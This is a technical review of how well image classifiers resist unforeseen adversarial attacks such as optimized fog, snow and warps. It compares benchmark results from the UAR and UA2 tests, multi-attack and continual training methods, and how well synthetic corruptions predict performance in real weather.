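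The benchmark's main score is the mean UAR over six held-out attacks. Two are weather attacks (fog and snow) and one is the elastic warp. The other three are a pixel attack with an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the pixel changes; an attack on the coefficients of a JPEG-compressed image; and Gabor noise, which covers the image with small striped patches. Defenders may train on L∞ and L2 pixel attacks.

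### Training on pixel attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 ResNet-50 models on these eight attacks at various budgets, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Budgets in the table are on the 255-level scale, so an L2 budget of 2,400 allows a typical change of about 6 levels per colour value.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
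| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

The best L2 training raised the mean score across the six held-out attacks from 14.0 to 50.7 but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. It helped substantially against every attack except fog. If the fog score did not change, the other five rose by about 44 points on average, so the mean of 50.7 is a poor measure of how well the model handles fog.

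A possible reason is that training on pixel attacks teaches a model to ignore faint differences between pixels. Thick fog reduces the scene to such differences, so the model may ignore them. Falling snow leaves most of the scene at full contrast. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

L∞ training also protected less well against held-out attacks when its budget was too large. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 improved the score against L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the mean over held-out attacks from 42.2 to 37.5. A researcher who tested only against L∞ attacks would have picked the model that did worse on held-out attacks. At a budget of 32, the mean was 31.8, only slightly better than the 30.7 from training with a budget of 1, and clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

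The best mean score is only about half of what training on each attack would achieve. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together used twice the compute and raised the mean only to 50.9.

### Random augmentation and more data

Kang, Sun and colleagues also tested models that had been trained without adversarial examples. These models had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the test used only their scores for 100 of them. Some were trained with AugMix, which randomly mixes simple image changes, Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to small patches, or Stylized ImageNet, which repaints the training images in other styles. The models also included ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50.

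| Model | Fog UAR | Snow UAR | Mean UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 16.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 23.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion training images | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

AugMix improved the fog and snow scores by 12.8 points each and slightly raised clean accuracy. Its mean score was far lower than that of L2 training. The two groups of models were trained on different data, but their undefended baselines of 13.2 and 14.0 are too close for that to explain the 27-point gap. AugMix may well be the better defence against fog alone, since L2 training barely helped there.

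The protection is still weak. A fog UAR of 28.6 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 21% over the six budgets, up from 12% without AugMix. Some of the smaller gains in the table may also mean little, since ResNet-18, a smaller network with no defence, scored 20.3 on fog, 4.5 points more than ResNet-50.

### The 2023 benchmark

Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks in 2023 and replaced the mean UAR with UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy). Unlike UAR, it uses one fixed budget for each of its eight core attacks and makes no comparison with a defender who knew the attack:

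$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A)$$

The core attacks are snow, elastic warps, JPEG, Gabor noise and four new ones. Wood overlays rings like those in timber, glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and pixel makes parts of the image blocky. Kaufmann and colleagues provide eleven extra attacks, including fog and blur, for fuller tests and for tuning defences. A defender may therefore tune a model on fog and still report a valid UA2.

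These are results at the medium budgets on the full set of 1,000 classes, for models from 2023 or earlier. "L∞" and "L2" mark models trained on those pixel attacks:

| Model | Clean | UA2 | Snow | Elastic | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 17.9% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ | 54.5% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
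| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 39.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ | 76.1% | 22.3% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Vision transformer (base), L∞ | 76.8% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 52.6% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 14.3% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline for future work because it beat L∞ training by 13.9% to 10.0% on average. But this lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for L2 and 10.4% for L∞, and the two models are nearly tied on snow and on elastic warps. The 2020 mean also includes a JPEG attack, which may account for some of L2's lead there.

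Against snow, training on pixel attacks is the most effective defence in the table. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.1% to about 15%, and the L∞-trained ConvNeXt reached 30.2%, still 46 points below its accuracy on clean images. The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large, a bigger and newer network, reached only 4.0%.

Against elastic warps, however, the two large models without adversarial training did best, at around 40%. CutMix, a random augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, helped ResNet-50 more than either kind of pixel training did. It also raised clean accuracy, whereas pixel training lowered it by 20 points.

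Combining L∞ training with PixMix, a random augmentation that mixes other pictures into the training images, looks promising. On CIFAR10, adding PixMix to L∞ training raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues don't break this result down by attack, so it is unclear how much of the gain applies to snow.

### Matching the snow results

In a test on 1,000 images, ResNet-50's accuracy was 74.8% under unoptimized snow and 3.1% under optimized snow. On the main benchmark, its accuracy under optimized snow was 0.1%.

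The difference between 3.1% and 0.1% is too large to be due to chance. If the true rate were 0.1%, the model would get about one of the 1,000 images right, not 31. Its average over the eight attacks was also much higher in the smaller test (13.2% compared with 1.6%), but the averages without optimization were nearly the same (56.4% and 55.2%). So the smaller test probably used a weaker search or smaller budgets. The fair comparison is between 74.8% and 3.1%, though the drop at the main benchmark's settings is probably a little larger.

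### DINOv2 and the strength of the search

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table, although it had no adversarial training. It also seemed to resist pixel attacks until Kaufmann and colleagues attacked it again with two parts of AutoAttack. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and the other targets specific wrong labels.

| Largest change per pixel | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, AutoAttack | L∞-trained ResNet-50, PGD | L∞-trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack |
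|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | 16.7% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| 4 levels | 15.3% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 33.8% |
| 8 levels | 14.4% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.4% |

The stronger attack lowered the L∞-trained model's accuracy by 3 to 6 points but reduced DINOv2's to zero. In the PGD column, quadrupling the budget lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with 23 for the L∞-trained model. Even without the stronger attack's results, this suggests that the PGD search against DINOv2 was getting stuck rather than running out of budget.

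Adjusting PGD's step size alone removed most of DINOv2's apparent resistance, reducing its accuracy at 4 levels from 15.3% to 0.8%. The snow and warp attacks in ImageNet-UA use ordinary PGD with fixed steps, so they may have got stuck on DINOv2 in the same way. AutoAttack can't test this directly because it changes pixels rather than snowflakes, but someone could add its step-size rule to the snow attack. DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained vision transformer by only 1.9 points, so a small correction could reverse their order.

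DINOv2's training on unlabelled images is not a good reason to expect it to resist attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested its predecessor, DINO, alongside a network trained on labelled images. Their accuracy on clean images was similar, at 75.3% for DINO and 76.1% for the other network. A mild PGD attack reduced DINO's accuracy to 25.7% and the other network's to 35.3%, and stronger attacks reduced both to almost zero.

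### The choice of attacks and budgets

Snow is the only weather attack in UA2 and makes up an eighth of the score, whereas fog and snow together make up a third of the 2020 mean. In the table, DINOv2 comes first on UA2 but falls behind all four pixel-trained models on snow, so someone choosing a model for snowy roads by its UA2 score would pick the wrong one.

Some core attacks also measure something other than worst-case robustness. Kaleidoscope images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3% even without optimization. Most of the errors therefore come from adding polygons, rather than from optimizing them, and a good score on this attack mainly shows that a model can classify cluttered images.

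The fixed budget also matters. AugMix raised ResNet-50's mean UAR by 10 points in the 2020 benchmark, but raised its UA2 in the 2023 version only from 1.6% to 3.5%. The attacks differ between the two versions, but the budgets probably explain much of the gap. The 2020 score includes budgets so small that they barely reduce the accuracy of a model trained on the attack, while the medium budgets of 2023 reduce an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to near zero. A defence that works in light snow but fails in heavy snow therefore improves UAR somewhat and UA2 hardly at all.

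Random variation matters less. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds for two models, the standard deviation of UA2 was at most 0.1 points.

### Newer tests

Two later studies tested more combinations of defence and attack, mostly on small images. They are weak evidence about the large vision models of 2026, and neither includes fog.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like UAR, their score divides a model's accuracy by that of a network trained on the same attack. The best model averaged 67.8 out of 100 across all 180 combinations of attack and strength. But every model scored 3.3 or lower on its worst combination, so each defence was nearly useless against at least one attack.

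Two of the nine attack types are warps, and these were generally the hardest to defend against. A model trained on L∞ attacks had the best score against elastic warps, 38.5. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst score, because of elastic warps. This resembles the 2020 result for L∞ training, where a better score on the known attack came with worse scores on others.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR10 models on one attack at a time and tested each model on twelve attacks, including snow and the other seven core attacks of ImageNet-UA. The table shows some of the models. "Xiao warp" is the attack by Xiao and colleagues that optimizes a separate displacement for every pixel.

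| Trained on | Clean | Snow | Elastic warp | Xiao warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 pixel attack | 91.1% | 24.6% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| L∞ pixel attack | 85.5% | 36.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| JPEG | 90.3% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 96.0% | 40.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Elastic warp | 94.1% | 53.7% | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| Xiao warp | 87.1% | 57.8% | 76.0% | 56.2% |

The models trained on warps did best against snow they had never seen, well ahead of both pixel-trained models but far below the 92.0% that a model trained on snow reached. The reason for their lead is unclear. The comparison between L2 and L∞ is uneven, since the L2 budget allowed a typical change of only about 2 levels per colour value and the L∞ budget allowed 8. The results also include no undefended model, so part of each snow score may not come from the training.

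Training on one warp doesn't guarantee protection against a similar one. The model trained on the Xiao warp did almost as well on elastic warps as the model trained on elastic warps. But the elastic-trained model kept only 7.5% accuracy under the Xiao warp. This is probably because the elastic attack smooths its displacements heavily, so the model wasn't trained on the finer distortions that the Xiao warp can produce.

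Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues then added a training penalty based on how far an attack can move the model's output scores. With L2 training and a strong penalty, accuracy under the unseen Xiao warp rose from 2% to 48%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The 48% figure needs testing with a stronger attack, because the attack used only 20 search steps and even 50 gave a misleading result for DINOv2. The penalty helped much less against snow, where a milder version raised the L2-trained model's accuracy from 24.6% to 28.7%. The milder penalty also raised snow accuracy for models trained on nine of the other eleven attacks, mostly by less than 4 points, but lowered it for those trained on elastic warps and on snow.

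Under another measure, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all twelve attacks. The L2-trained model scored 0.1% and the L∞-trained model 1.3%, and the milder penalty raised both to about 6%. In a test with only four attacks, the L2-trained model with the strong penalty had scored 31%.

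## What does training directly on weather attacks achieve?

A defender who knows which attack to expect can train the model on it. This works far better against that attack than any defence built for something else, but it can leave the model nearly defenceless against others. Researchers have therefore also trained models on several attacks together, or added new attacks one at a time.

### One known attack

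Kang, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on each attack in their 2020 benchmark, at several maximum budgets. For each training image, they picked a random wrong label and a random budget between zero and the maximum, then ran the attack against the current model for 10 steps, or 30 for elastic warps. They trained the model only on the attacked images. Varying the budget improved accuracy against milder versions of the attack. An attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so this method takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 31 times for warps.

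The best UAR against each attack was above 80, and often above 90. Even a model trained on the attack scores below 100 unless it is the best such model at all six budgets. The same results look like this as plain accuracy:

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50, average | Best after training on the attack, average | Same, at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12% | 75% | 65% |
| Snow | 8% | 68% | 41% |
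| Elastic warp | 17% | 67% | 23% |

These gains are much larger than those from AugMix. The test attack used 200 steps, and cutting that to 50 barely changed the results. This suggests that the attack was close to its maximum strength, although a search that got stuck early would give the same results.

### How far snow training carries over

Kang, Sun and colleagues also tested every trained model against every attack, and concluded that a defence built for one attack does not necessarily protect against others. The CIFAR10 tests by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues allow a closer look at snow. The table compares their snow-trained model with the model trained on each attack:

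| Attack in the test | Model trained on snow | Model trained on that attack |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Glitch | 48.0% | 90.8% |
| Wood | 31.5% | 93.0% |
| Gabor noise | 30.1% | 92.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 22.4% | 92.0% |
| Elastic warp | 15.2% | 79.5% |
| Pixel | 7.2% | 88.4% |
| JPEG | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| L2 pixel attack | 0.1% | 70.0% |
| Xiao warp | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| L∞ pixel attack | 0.0% | 51.0% |

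The snow-trained model averaged 14% accuracy on the eleven attacks it had not seen. Models trained on warps or L∞ attacks kept 37% to 58% accuracy under snow, but the snow-trained model kept only 15% under elastic warps and almost none under the Xiao warp and L∞ attacks. So a defender who can train on only one attack should probably not choose snow, unless snow is the only attack that matters.

Snow training barely lowered accuracy on clean images. The snow-trained model scored 95.9%, about the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same type in the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues. The model may just have learned to ignore small bright marks, which would explain its high score on snow and its poor results elsewhere. The tests didn't include a fog attack, so they don't show whether snow training helps against fog.

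### Training on several attacks at once

If training on one attack doesn't cover the others, the obvious step is to train on all of them. Write Lₖ for the loss on an image after attack k, with n attacks in the set. The main options are to train on the worst attack for each image, on all of them equally, or on one drawn at random:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k L_k\Big],\qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_k L_k\Big],\qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_k\big[L_k\big]$$

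Suppose the losses on an image are 2 under fog, 0.5 under snow and 0.2 under a warp. The worst-of-set rule trains only on the fog image. The averaging rule trains on all three, using their mean loss of 0.9. The random rule trains on one of the three, chosen at random.

Worst-of-set and average training must run every attack on every image, so their cost grows in proportion to n. Random training runs one attack per image however many there are. If the draw gives each attack the same chance, its objective equals the average one, so it should reach a similar result with noisier steps. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested all three rules on CIFAR10 with L2 and L∞ pixel attacks, the Xiao warp and an attack that shifts colours:

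| Rule | Training time | Clean | Average of four attacks | Correct under all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the set | 61 hours | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% |
| Average | 52 hours | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% |
| Random | 13 hours | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% |

Random training did as well as averaging in a quarter of the time. Worst-of-set training scored seven points higher on the strictest measure, but it didn't improve average accuracy and lost two to three points on clean images. Its extra computation makes sense if an opponent can choose the attack for each image, which nobody can do with natural weather.

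### Why resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no model can resist two particular attacks, even though a separate model could resist each. Their simplest example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

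$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost pure noise, with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 for class +1 and −300 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time.

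An L∞ attack with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature by 0.06. This moves their sum from about 300 to about −300 but hardly changes the strong feature. An L1 attack limits the total change across all features. With a budget of 2, it can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the L∞ attack, and a model that relies on the weak features resists only the L1 attack.

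No combination of the two kinds of feature solves this. Suppose the L1 attack flips the strong feature of a class +1 input, and the L∞ attack raises the weak features of a class −1 input by 0.06. In both cases, the strong feature is now −1 with probability p and the weak features average +0.03. The two inputs follow the same distribution, so any given prediction is wrong for one of the two classes. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always predicting +1.

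Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to rotations and shifts by placing the features on a grid. A shift of up to 3 pixels each way, for example, can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and so hide it among the noisy features. A model that resists the shifts has to ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak features, which L∞ noise can reverse. With N possible positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

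The proof shows that such a conflict can occur, but not that it occurs in photographs. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data. The proof also doesn't cover fog or snow. A conflict with weather would require two attacks that can make images of different classes look alike, as in the example.

### The trade-off on real images

On CIFAR10, the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained models on L∞ noise of up to 4 brightness levels and on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts:

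| Trained on | L∞ noise | Rotation and shift | Correct under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 71.0% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the two | average of both: 72.4% | | 65.7% |

Without any conflict, a single model could at best match both specialists and score 71.0% in the last column. Joint training reached 65.7%, so it lost about five points to the conflict or to imperfect training. That loss is small compared with the 57-point gain over the better specialist, which scored 8.7%.

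The jointly trained models also classified all of their attacked training images correctly, so they could fit both attacks at once and made errors only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models memorized more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. If so, more training images might help.

They also describe a simple partial workaround. Their rotated CIFAR10 images have black corners, so a program could send those images to the rotation-trained model and all others to the noise-trained one. This would match the average accuracy of the two specialized models, but the jointly trained networks did not learn to do this. Fog and snow are easy to tell apart by eye, so the same method might work for weather if an attacker can't fool the part that chooses the model.

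On ImageNet, the results for joint training were worse. Adding L∞ training to L2 training had raised the mean UAR by only 0.2 points. Kang, Sun and colleagues also combined L∞ attacks with elastic warps, using the worst-of-set rule:

| Training (maximum budgets) | UAR against L∞ | UAR against elastic warps |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic 8 | 31 | 91 |
| L∞ 4 and elastic 2 | 68 | 63 |
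| L∞ 8 and elastic 4 | 35 | 65 |
| L∞ 16 and elastic 8 | 69 | 43 |

None of the joint models matched even the weakest elastic training against warps. The first combination is a reasonable compromise, since it lost 5 points on warps and gained 31 on L∞ attacks. The second is strange because it scored 16 points lower on warps than training on warps alone, with no gain on L∞ attacks. A conflict between the attacks would not explain the lack of improvement on either. Something probably went wrong in the optimization, so these figures overstate the conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

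### Perturbations that occur together

Training on two attacks separately does not prepare a model for both in the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by splitting one budget between two attacks. With an even split, for example, the attacker can rotate an image by up to 15 degrees and add noise of up to 2 levels, instead of 30 degrees or 4 levels. This mixture lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

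Mixtures of distortions matter because rain often comes with poor light and a wet lens. In the rain attack on OpenCLIP by Hu and colleagues, rain and lighting together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A defence trained on fog and snow separately could still fail on images that contain both.

### When training defeats only the search

A model can also lower its training loss by making the attack's search fail, without becoming robust. This is usually called gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh found it in a handwritten-digit network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together. The network seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

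They traced the cause to the first layer, which had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Most pixels in these images are black. Brightening a black pixel slightly has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero. L1 and L2 limits allow an attack to push a few pixels well past the threshold, where they would cause errors, but a gradient-based search doesn't find those changes because it starts where the gradient is zero.

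A network trained on snow could learn a similar threshold for flakes. The snow-trained CIFAR10 model's 92.0% accuracy therefore needs testing with a gradient-free search. The published snow attack takes only 20 gradient steps on CIFAR10, compared with 100 on ImageNet.

### Methods meant to generalize

Some training methods try to protect against attacks that the defender has not listed. Kaufmann and colleagues compared several of them by UA2, the average accuracy under their eight held-out attacks. These are their results on CIFAR10:

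| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| L∞, budget 8 of 255 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| Meta noise generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L∞, budget 4 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞, budget 4, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞, budget 8, in the PixMix test | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞, budget 8, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| L2, budget 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| L∞, budget 4, 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
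| L2, budget 0.5, 50 million generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% |

Meta noise generation trains an extra network that learns which noise to add to the training images so that the classifier resists several pixel attacks. It beat the L∞-trained model by 11.3 points. The paper's main text reports a gain of almost 30 points over an unusually weak L2 model, from 21.4% to 51.1%. The gain is about 5 points over another L2 model in the same paper, which scored 45.8%.

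Training on more data worked at least as well as the special methods. The last two rows use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make a training set a thousand times larger than CIFAR10. They match the scores of meta noise generation and have higher clean accuracy. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's finding that jointly trained models handle their training images perfectly but fail on new ones.

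Adding PixMix to adversarial training raised both UA2 and clean accuracy at either L∞ budget, whereas doubling the budget from 4 to 8 raised UA2 by 4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% on a smaller network, so random augmentation and adversarial training seem to help in different ways.

Perceptual adversarial training limits how far the attack may move an image in a classifier's hidden layers, using that distance to estimate how different the image looks to a person. This budget can include small warps that a pixel budget leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It scored 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for L2 training and 17.5% for L∞ training. Its clean accuracy of 75.0% was also higher than L2 training's 71.6%.

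Adding variation regularization raised the score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 69.4%. This method penalizes the largest distance between the model's outputs for any two perturbed versions x′ and x″ of the same image:

$$R_{\text{VR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2$$

Here h is the model's output, S(xᵢ) is the set of allowed perturbations of image i, and m is the number of images. If an attack can move a score of 2 down to 1 or up to 5, the penalty for that image is 4.

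These scores don't measure how much the methods help against snow, but Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues measured this for variation regularization on CIFAR10. The penalty raised accuracy against snow from 24.6% to 29.1% for an L2-trained model and from 36.8% to 39.2% for an L∞-trained one. General methods are therefore still far from replacing direct training on snow.

### Adding new attacks over time

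Retraining from scratch for every new attack is slow. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues instead train a model on one attack for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tune it for 10 more passes whenever a new attack appears. Fine-tuning may make the model less robust to the earlier attacks.

Their remedy is the same penalty that improved robustness to unseen attacks. They justify it with a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks, where r is the furthest an attack can move the model's output:

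$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\;\le\;\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D,\qquad r_k(x)=\max_{x'\in S_k(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2$$

M limits how fast the loss can change with the output, and D is a statistical error that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the output far, the two losses must be similar. Training adds λ times the average of r to the loss. For example, if an attack changes the output scores from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.4, 1.3), the distance is 1.0. With λ = 0.5, this adds 0.5 to the loss, even though the first class still has the higher score.

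The bound includes the movement caused by the unknown attack, which a defender can't measure in advance. Keeping r₁ small therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the unknown attack. It helps only if the model's steadiness under the known attack carries over to the unknown one.

In the main experiment, the attacks arrive in the order L2, Xiao warp, L∞ and colour shift. Fine-tuning can use only the newest attack, the worst attack for each image, or "replay", which picks one of the known attacks for each batch and favours those with the highest error rates. If three attacks have error rates of 30%, 40% and 60%, replay picks them 23%, 31% and 46% of the time. These are the results on CIFAR10:

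| Fine-tuning | L2 after adding the warp | Warp when added | Warp after two more attacks | All four at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack | 45.5% | 54.5% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 62.2% | 61.5% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| Replay | 57.9% | 54.3% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Replay, with penalty | 59.2% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
| Worst of the set | 57.1% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

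Before the model was trained on the warp, its accuracy under the L2 attack was about 70% with or without the penalty. Fine-tuning on only the warp lowered that accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by less than 8 with it. But the penalty alone did not prevent forgetting over the whole sequence, since accuracy under the warp still fell from 61.5% to 25.8%. Replay mattered more, and with both replay and the penalty, the model kept 90% of its accuracy under the warp.

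Replay with the penalty took about 27 hours in total, less than half the time of worst-of-set training from scratch, which scored 37.4% on all four attacks. Worst-of-set fine-tuning without the penalty took equally long and scored slightly higher than replay with the penalty, so the penalty shows little advantage on this measure.

The results depended heavily on the dataset and the first attack. The penalty lowered the final score under replay from 10.6% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 36.3% to 42.6% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Starting with L∞ instead of L2 and adding the other three attacks later gave 50.6% on Imagenette without any penalty, but that model had already scored 50.3% on all four attacks before any fine-tuning. Choosing a good first attack therefore mattered more than the penalty or the later training.

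Neither sequence includes weather, but Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tested 144 pairs of a first and a second attack on Imagenette. For a model trained on L2 attacks and then on snow, the penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under both by 7.9 points. For a CIFAR10 model trained on snow with no fine-tuning, the penalty (λ = 0.2) raised accuracy under elastic warps from 15.2% to 40.6%, while accuracy under snow fell only from 92.0% to 89.7%. Accuracy under L∞ attacks stayed at zero.

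Individual results like these can be unreliable. For a model trained on elastic warps, accuracy under the Xiao warp was 7.5% without the penalty, and 51.4%, 17.6% and 40.1% with λ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The penalty's real effect is unlikely to vary so erratically, so the differences between training runs, or failures of the 20-step search, must be large.

Using random noise instead of an optimized attack in the penalty takes less computation. In an L∞-trained CIFAR10 model, the random-noise penalty raised accuracy under the Xiao warp from 6.3% to 42.3%, compared with 19.5% for the optimized penalty at the strength tested. But it lowered accuracy under snow from 36.8% to 33.4% and clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0%. During fine-tuning, random noise made the results worse for many pairs of attacks.

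## How well does simulated weather predict performance in real weather?

Simulating weather saves labelling work because a program can add fog to photographs that people have already labelled. Photographs of real fog need new labels, and the fog may hide the objects to be labelled. The best evidence on whether simulated tests predict real performance comes from segmenting street scenes, and it covers ordinary simulated weather rather than optimized weather.

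### Real bad-weather data

The main collection of this kind is *ACDC*. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove through Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and at night, then drove the same routes again in clear daylight. They used GPS readings to match each bad-weather image with a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense.

Annotators first labelled every pixel they could identify in the bad-weather image alone. They then used the clear image and the original video to correct mistakes and fill gaps, so a car that fog hides can still get a label. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average. The 19 classes are the same as in Cityscapes, so researchers can test a model trained on Cityscapes without changing it.

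Older sets with pixel labels were much smaller. These are the numbers of labelled images, as Sakaridis and colleagues counted them in 2021:

| Data set | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,006 |
| BDD100K | 23 | 213 | 765 | 345 |
| Raincouver | 0 | 326 | 0 | 95 |
| WildDash | 10 | 13 | 26 | 13 |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
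| Dark Zurich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 201 |

BDD100K's labels for bad-weather images contain severe errors, and Raincouver has only three classes. For object detection, Seeing Through Fog has real foggy scenes, but it is limited in scale.

HRNet, a strong segmentation network of the time, was trained only on Cityscapes and scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes and 35.3% on ACDC. The camera and the country also changed between the two datasets, so weather doesn't explain all of the drop.

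### Synthetic corruptions compared with ACDC

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes in simulated and real weather. They applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3 of 5, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They then ran the same models on ACDC. The models covered 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023).

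They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the models' scores on the two tests lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The last column applies the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval to 26 independent models:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
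| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the models are closely related, such as six sizes of SegFormer. Even so, synthetic snow clearly predicts performance in real snow better than synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog. The 15 corruptions do not include rain.

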